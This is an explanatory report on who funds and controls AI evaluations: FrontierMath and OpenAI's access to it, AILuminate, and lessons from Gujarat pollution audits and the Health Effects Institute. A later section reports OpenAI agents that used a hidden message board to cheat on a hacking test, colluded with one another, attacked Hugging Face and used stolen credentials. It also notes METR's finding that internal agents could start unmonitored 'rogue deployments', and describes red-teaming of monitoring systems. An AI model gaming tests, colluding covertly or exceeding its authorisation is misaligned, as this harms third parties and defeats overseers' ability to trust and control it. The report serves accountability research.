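The quality of the tests that OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees rely on limits what they can know, and a developer sometimes pays for a test that its own models will take. One well-documented example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses to measure how capable AI models are. OpenAI paid for the test, owned most of the problems and could see most of the solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because they contained errors.

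### Why a mathematics test matters

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the test in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The problems had to be new and unpublished so that they could not have been in a model's training data. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, and the chance of guessing it is less than 1%. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

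FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, which does not by itself make a model harmful, but decisions about safety depend on how capable models are. Developers' safety policies typically call for stronger safeguards once a model passes some threshold of ability, and forecasters use test scores to estimate when that will happen. If a score understates a model's ability, people may prepare too late. A developer could also pay for a test of hacking or biological skill on the same terms.

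### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical advice. Epoch explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can read all the problems and all but about 50 of the solutions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

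Neither OpenAI nor Epoch has published the price. One outsider used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the test cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Even the high estimate would be less than half of the $4.1 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in April 2024 alone.

OpenAI therefore paid for the test, commissioned it and took it. Its rivals took the same test without having seen the problems.

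### What the mathematicians knew

The contract also let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of its role. Epoch asked to disclose it before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, as Fortune (2025) reported. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

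A contractor for Epoch made the complaint public in January 2025, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To keep the problems from leaking, Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email or use online editing tools. The contractor thought most contributors believed that only Epoch would hold the answers. According to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), a Stanford student said that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

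Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied that the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing who was funding the work and what the funder could see. Epoch later admitted that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though not that the company was OpenAI, and that it had not done so systematically. The contract therefore does not explain why many contributors were told nothing about the sponsorship.

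Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath might have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known that OpenAI was funding it. One critic pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a charitable nonprofit than they would from OpenAI. There is no evidence that Epoch kept quiet to recruit them, and poor coordination among its staff could also explain why it didn't tell the mathematicians.

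Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to publish the same information. Its FrontierMath pages now disclose OpenAI's role. But Epoch AI's *Funders* gives exact sums for most large donations and none for its work for companies, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Epoch's main donor, Coefficient, kept funding it after the dispute, giving another $8.5 million in April 2025.

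### Did the access change any score?

OpenAI is known to have access to the FrontierMath problems, but is only suspected of misusing it. Besiroglu said that OpenAI's agreement not to train models on the problems was only verbal. Contributors replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, because companies sometimes train on test material without noticing.

OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without training on the problems. A company with the answers can test dozens of experimental models and keep whichever method scores best, whereas a rival has to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath in any way to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test on a set of problems whose solutions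 OpenAI hadn't seen. That set was still unfinished, although Besiroglu had written as though it already existed.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's own, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated. OpenAI may have given its model more computing time or better supporting software, and it used 180 problems while Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI had also announced two scores for o3, one of them no higher than 10%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

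Epoch AI has since compared how later OpenAI models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the fullest results. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch gave OpenAI no access to 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
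|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The first row shows the pattern we would expect if OpenAI's models had memorised some answers, and the other two show the opposite. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. But 53 problems are too few to establish whether the models memorised answers. Allowing for chance, the gap in the first row could plausibly be as large as 25 percentage points, or as much as 5 points in the other direction.

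This comparison also can't detect the subtler advantage. If OpenAI had used the problems to choose better training methods, its models would have improved at mathematics generally, including on the problems it hadn't seen. Any such advantage can't have been decisive for long, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the top position in June 2026 without the same access. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access raised any score, but outsiders can't rule it out.

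### Errors in 42% of the problems

Many of the problems were faulty, though the argument was about who could see the answers. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before Epoch accepted it, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images. Epoch AI's later *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

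Models exposed some errors by giving answers that turned out to be right. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading software and one in the wording, and raised several models' scores. It also found that it had misstated one of its published example problems, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

On 11 May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them thoroughly. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The share of problems corrected or removed was similar in the main set (43%) and Tier 4 (38%).

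Epoch published the number of corrections and removals in each tier and kept the old version of the test available. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so most outsiders have to trust Epoch about the rest. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) described the errors as small but critical and said that scores had risen across the board while the models' rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

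The size of the rise is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction (roughly 17 of 48 private problems) and 72.5% afterwards (roughly 30 of 41), and attributes most of the change to the corrected problems. But Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so the model would have had to solve nearly all of them to improve that much. Different test settings or luck probably explain part of the rise.

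The old scores had made the models look weaker than they were. Epoch had estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time, after allowing for an error rate of 10%. Because the actual error rate was much higher, models may have failed some of those problems only because the expected answer was wrong. In a test of biological skill, the same kind of mistake would make a model seem less dangerous than it was.

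The correction also gives some evidence against the earlier suspicion. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the answers would have received credit for repeating the wrong ones, so its score should have fallen, or at least risen less than other models' scores, when Epoch corrected them. Epoch reported higher scores for all models and similar rankings, which counts against memorisation on a large scale. This doesn't rule out a few memorised answers, and some of the errors were not in the answers.

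### Did the funding cause the errors?

OpenAI's money may not have caused these mistakes, although pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat have shown that who pays a checker can change what the checker reports. Wrong answers lowered the scores of OpenAI's models along with everyone else's, so the company had no obvious reason to want them. The problems were also extremely difficult, and a reviewer who can see the author's solution can easily make the same mistake. Epoch might have made as many errors with a charity's money, and no version of the test with a different funder exists for comparison.

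The contract may have made the errors harder to find, because Epoch needed permission to show the problems to other parties. But Epoch would have had to keep the problems secret no matter who paid, because models could have learned the answers if they were on the internet. OpenAI was well placed to spot mistakes, since it had the solutions and powerful models to check them with, but it is unclear whether it noticed any before the review.

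OpenAI probably paid for the review as well. Epoch lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, but doesn't give a price or confirm that this was the review behind the June correction. Coefficient had given $70,000 for improvements to the test in March 2025. Paying for the review would give OpenAI a conflict of interest, since it benefits from corrections that raise its own scores, but these corrections raised its competitors' scores too.

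The way the reviewers chose which problems to examine may have biased the review. If they focused on problems where strong models disagreed with the official answer, they would mostly find errors that had lowered models' scores and tend to miss problems where the models and the official answer were wrong in the same way. Human checking reduces this risk only if people also examine problems that the AI review did not flag.

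### How MLCommons shares control of AILuminate

Unlike FrontierMath, AILuminate is a safety test, and many companies share the payment and the decisions. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, launched it in December 2024. The consortium's members, which include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, pay fees. Working groups develop its tests, normally by consensus and by vote if they can't reach it. No company can set the content alone, but companies whose models may be tested help decide what counts as an unsafe answer.

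The first version of AILuminate had 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Developers could practise on half of them. MLCommons kept the other half for official grading and also withheld the software that evaluates the answers. Members' and non-members' models are graded the same way.

The grade depends mostly on how often a model gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system built from openly available models. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers to 1% of the hidden prompts, or 120. A member's model with 100 unsafe answers would get "Good", which covers rates from half to one and a half times the reference. Fewer than 60 would earn "Very Good", and more than 360 would mean "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 unsafe answers, which none of the first models tested met.

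This protects against one company having an advantage over its rivals, but not against an interest they all share. Members may still agree on a lenient definition of a hazard. Customers could also easily misunderstand a "Good" grade, which means only that a model is about as safe as the reference system.

AILuminate's grades could also be wrong because of simple mistakes. If its judging software wrongly marked 1 in 500 safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would get about 24 bad marks and miss the top grade. MLCommons could find such mistakes by having people check a sample of the judgements, and this would work equally well no matter who had paid for the test.

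### Which safeguard fixes which problem

The two tests combine safeguards that people often treat as interchangeable, although each addresses a different problem.

| Safeguard | Hidden funding | Privileged access | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell contributors and the public who pays and who sees the answers | Solves it | Reveals it but does not remove it | No effect |
| Keep some problems from every developer | No effect | Helps to detect memorised answers | Makes errors harder for outsiders to find |
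| Give no developer the official problems | No effect | Removes most of it | Makes errors harder for outsiders to find |
| Have new experts solve a sample without seeing the answers | No effect | No effect | Finds many errors |

Withholding problems from a developer also doesn't fully protect them. When a tester runs a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could in principle keep it. For this reason, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers. It can't do that with models that only their developers can run, including OpenAI's most capable ones.

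The last safeguard in the table would have helped FrontierMath most. If new mathematicians had solved 30 randomly chosen problems without seeing the official solutions, they would probably have found errors in about 12 or 13 of them. They could have worked under a confidentiality agreement, though Epoch might have needed OpenAI's permission to show them the problems.

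## Separating payment from findings in Gujarat and at the Health Effects Institute

Researchers in pollution control have come closer to testing whether funders affect findings than anyone can with the FrontierMath project, which can't be rerun with a different funder. In the Indian state of Gujarat, an experiment changed how factories' auditors were assigned work and paid. In the United States, the Health Effects Institute has studied vehicle emissions since 1980 with money from both the motor industry and the agency that regulates it. Both arrangements try to stop the people who pay from influencing the findings, which credit-rating agencies had failed to do.

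### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds and similar investments by how likely investors are to be repaid. Before the crash of 1929, investors' subscriptions funded the agencies. In 1970 the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee. This issuer-pays model is the financial version of the subject-pays model, in which the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. An issuer wants a high grade and can go to another agency if the first seems likely to give a low one.

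From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated. Many later proved far riskier than the grade implied. The Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's had known by 2006 that their ratings were inaccurate, and that the need to accommodate the investment bankers who brought them business had affected the ratings. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* reported that Jerome Fons, a former Moody's economist, put much of the blame on issuers paying for ratings and shopping around for them.

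The subcommittee listed other problems too: poor mortgage data, vague criteria, too few staff, and regulations that pushed banks to buy highly rated securities. So we can't tell from the crisis how much of the error came from the method of payment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a more direct comparison between two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

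### The audit market in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of paying auditors in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to send a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

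The court had required auditors to hold relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and had barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. It had also allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

Low audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most audits only a cursory look. Industry had tried unsuccessfully to abolish the audits in court because the regulator did not follow them up.

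### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what the audit found. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, in the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these "backchecks" could happen. The colleges audited only a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for work.

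In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the factories' auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that auditors' truthfulness is generally impossible to observe.

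### False reports and actual emissions

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of factories just within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% above the limit, while the auditors had reported just 7%.

The table gives approximate results for all the pollutants together, calculated from the estimates that Duflo and colleagues published.

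| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

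Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other factories. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and the factories varied so much that, for one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations was more than the entire legal limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

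Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, but many remained over the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because an honest audit was unlikely to bring a severe penalty for a factory slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's electricity, compared with fewer than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

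### Five changes in one package

The experiment changed five things together: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned, whether anyone remeasured the readings and, in the second year, whether accuracy raised the auditor's pay. We therefore can't tell what pooled payment would achieve alone. The Gujarat results would support a proposal to pay AI evaluators from pooled fees only if it included the other changes too.

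Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even if they were paid from a central pool. If nobody remeasured the pollution, auditors could keep the higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the factory. Even an auditor assigned at random can't do a proper audit if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

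There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system, though not from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck, apparently because they realised another was possible. Both findings suggest that remeasurement accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, since the bonus also depended on it.

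The researchers had raised the pool's money for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on the factories. Factories might resist paying one or try to influence whoever ran the pool. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

The regulator certified the auditors, told factories to take part, and could penalise them for what the audits revealed. A missing audit could lead to closure, but about 30% of the factories in each group still submitted none in the first year.

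### A research institute with opposed funders

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) separates payment from findings without a market in auditors. By its own account, it grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor-industry chief executives, who wanted science that both sides could trust. The EPA typically provides half of HEI's core funding, and vehicle and engine makers provide the other half.

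The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors have to agree on HEI's board. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies through open competition and oversees them, while the separate Review Committee examines the finished work. HEI publishes every result with the Review Committee's commentary, whether or not the result suits the sponsors. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund asked its grantees to arrange their own peer review.

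The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says its sponsors have a say in its five-year research plan, but not in selecting or evaluating studies. Carmakers can therefore influence which questions HEI studies, but so can the EPA. HEI's public funding also brings public scrutiny. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined HEI's structure, internal controls and research quality.

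HEI has applied its publication rule to its own mistakes. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model used in most studies of short-term changes in pollution and health, including a large one that HEI had funded. HEI published revised analyses with new commentaries.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest test began with a 1993 study in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference in death rates between the cities with the most and least fine-particle pollution.

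In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted outsiders to check the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The EPA urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to open the data to other analysts. Both institutions then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it full access to the data, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000).

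The original researchers kept ownership of their data. Under a written agreement, the new team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. HEI could show the data to its own reviewers only if they agreed to keep it confidential, and neither HEI nor the team could knowingly share it with anyone else without the original researchers' written consent.

HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project. The panel invited critics and the original researchers to a public workshop to discuss what the reanalysis should test. Thirteen teams applied. The panel looked for conflicts of interest on both sides, including research meant to support a position on the new limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. HEI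 later set up a different panel to review the team's results and printed the original researchers' comments in the same report.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few coding errors that made little difference. The estimate for the Six Cities study changed from 26% to 28%, and the estimate for the Cancer Society study changed from 17% to 18%.

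The team then tried other methods and added factors that the critics thought the original researchers had neglected. Most of these changes had little effect, but three weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. In the Six Cities study, the link became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant, when the team allowed for the general decline in fine particles during the study. In the Cancer Society data, it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed, and cautioned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

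### How far the two sides accepted it

The EPA, industry and Congress all supported the reanalysis before anyone knew the result, which made it harder for any of them to dismiss the method afterwards. The EPA and industry also both funded HEI, neither could choose the analysts, and critics could see their objections tested. The report's findings partly supported each side, since they confirmed the original calculations but identified uncertainties about which pollutant was to blame.

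The argument continued after the reanalysis. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012) describes later criticism by Moolgavkar, who questioned the statistical models and whether they applied at low levels of pollution. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), published by a free-market think tank, argues that the association was too weak to justify the limits, but it quotes the original figures of 26% and 17% without disputing the arithmetic. The reanalysis seems to have largely settled whether the researchers had calculated correctly, though people could still disagree about what the numbers meant.

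The motor industry paid for half of HEI, but this did not commit it to accepting the institute's findings either. When carmakers later sought weaker fuel-economy rules, their trade association used other research to cast doubt on the health effects of air pollution, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Advisers Got Oil Funding For Studies Against Car Rule*. The regulator also changed its position in January 2026, when the EPA announced that it would stop calculating the money saved by preventing illness and deaths from fine particles and ozone, according to Cleanfax's *New EPA Budget at All-Time Low*, which cited NBC News.

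### What AI evaluators could copy

The Gujarat backchecks worked because both teams could measure the same thing at the same outlet in the same unit, and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be checked in nearly the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a second evaluator can send the same requests to the same version with the same settings. A result of 900 would be too low to put down to chance and would need an explanation. For this check to work, the developer would have to keep that version available, and the two evaluators would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a refusal.

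Many claims about AI safety can't be checked this way. Evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring how likely a model is to pursue hidden goals or how adequate its safeguards are. Even FrontierMath scores can depend on computing time and supporting software. An accuracy bonus would be risky where the second measurement is no more reliable than the first, because it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other.

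HEI's approach suits disputed claims better. Krewski's team had no instrument that could measure deaths from pollution directly, so it had to test whether the conclusion held under other reasonable methods. AI evaluators could do the same with a developer's test records, under a similar agreement to protect confidential material. But the reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication, and a developer might replace a model several times in that period. Such a reanalysis would be more useful for lasting questions, such as whether a type of test predicts harm, than for deciding whether to release a model next month.

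Random assignment would also be harder in AI, which has only a few frontier developers and few evaluators with the skill to test their models. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as evaluators of AI companies probably would. Longer assignments would save effort but give evaluators and companies more time to become friendly.

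Both arrangements also depended on public authority. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had a reason to pollute less because the regulator could cut off their electricity. At HEI, an agency that can regulate the carmakers balances their money with an equal share of its own. AI companies could copy the two committees and the publication rule on their own, but a fund that only they paid for would lack that balance. Charitable donors could supply half the money, but they would not have a regulator's power to act on the findings.

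## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators of AI companies

Charitable donors pay for some of the best-known outside checks on AI developers, but the developers decide whether the checks happen. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations that a developer only agrees to from those it commissions and pays for, and argues that the developer controls the terms of both. Four American states passed laws on outside evaluators in 2026, but only the Illinois law requires any developer to undergo an evaluation.

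### Evaluators who refuse company money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, keeps its income largely separate from the companies it examines and states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

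METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*. Barnes, METR's founder, described an earlier, less strict policy in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes*. Under that policy, METR would accept gifts from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The current rule covers employees but not shareholders. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donor, Jaan Tallinn, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Nothing suggests that this has made a review more lenient, but readers of the reviews might want to know about it. In its short statement on conflicts of interest, METR promises to reduce them where possible and to disclose "any unmitigated conflicts" in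 its assessments of companies.

The companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. METR uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a company stopped supplying them, METR's costs would rise.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies partly fund. Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, has a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

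### What an invitation brings

METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. One of its employees also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

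METR had its widest access for its first Frontier Risk Report. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning they would run without people knowing. An evaluator that depends on companies for access can therefore still publish findings the companies would not welcome.

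The companies' power over publication varies by agreement. For the Frontier Risk Report, they could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI had broader power over METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR disclosed in a note at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that this was not true of any other report on its website.

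Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints from other evaluators that developers withheld details of their models and demanded results very quickly. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as small outfits that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A company can still influence an evaluator that refuses its money, because donors cannot provide access to unreleased models and an evaluator that offends the company may not be invited back.

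### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. On 26 August, the two groups published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR.

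METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan allowed two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps, according to passages that readers quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy (METR, 2026), so donors paid for the investigators' work. OpenAI paid for the tokens they used, which came to about $400,000 at its list prices. It also supplied the evidence and decided the scope.

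Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thanks OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and providing about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He thinks this set an excellent precedent.

The agreement limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. It ruled out examining whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had reached, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were good enough. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

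The investigators also could not query the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyze the transcripts in the time they had, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They disclosed one case in which the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials maliciously and deceptively.

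OpenAI could redact the report. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the report's opening, the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This statement helps readers assess the redactions, but it can't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave the investigators.

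The investigators published unflattering findings and disclosed the limits of their investigation. One commenter therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent, on the grounds that OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. But the scope left out the questions that OpenAI's managers would have found hardest to answer, such as why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs would work.

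Greenblatt's account of the agreement does not mention any duty for OpenAI to respond to the findings or act on them. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. OpenAI later paused some of its training and let outsiders attack its monitoring system, apparently by choice. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI explained itself to people who could question it but could not impose consequences.

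In July, a few weeks before its report, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would focus on what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, outsiders would conduct or at least review them. The August investigation covered the agents' stated reasons but barely examined how those reasons arose in training.

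### The evaluators promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges inside their companies to examine models before release. A permanent evaluator would not need a new invitation after each incident, and one with access to OpenAI's training records might have noticed the message boards in May.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build a full evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues name no comparable partner for OpenAI. METR and Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI in October doing what looked much like embedded evaluation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI counts this work towards its promise.

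Accenture can supply far more staff than METR, but it has different commercial interests. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. That rule might not be enough for a consultancy, which can also earn fees by helping other businesses adopt AI. A harsh report on a popular model could make those services harder to sell, even if the developer bought only the evaluation.

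The terms of the contract will matter more than the evaluators' access to Anthropic's offices. If Anthropic can end the arrangement after an unfavorable report, Accenture has a reason to avoid writing one. If Accenture needs permission to publish, its embedded evaluators may be able to tell the public less than METR could in August, even if they know much more.

By mid-October, companies and evaluators were already disputing which findings would become public. On 15 October Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues criticise as vague. It leaves open who decides how much access is enough, and in practice the developer will decide as long as it controls the computers.

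### What the state laws require

State legislators have mostly focused on recognising evaluators. Their laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an outside body that a public authority accepts as qualified to check AI systems.

| Law | What it does | Must a developer undergo an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
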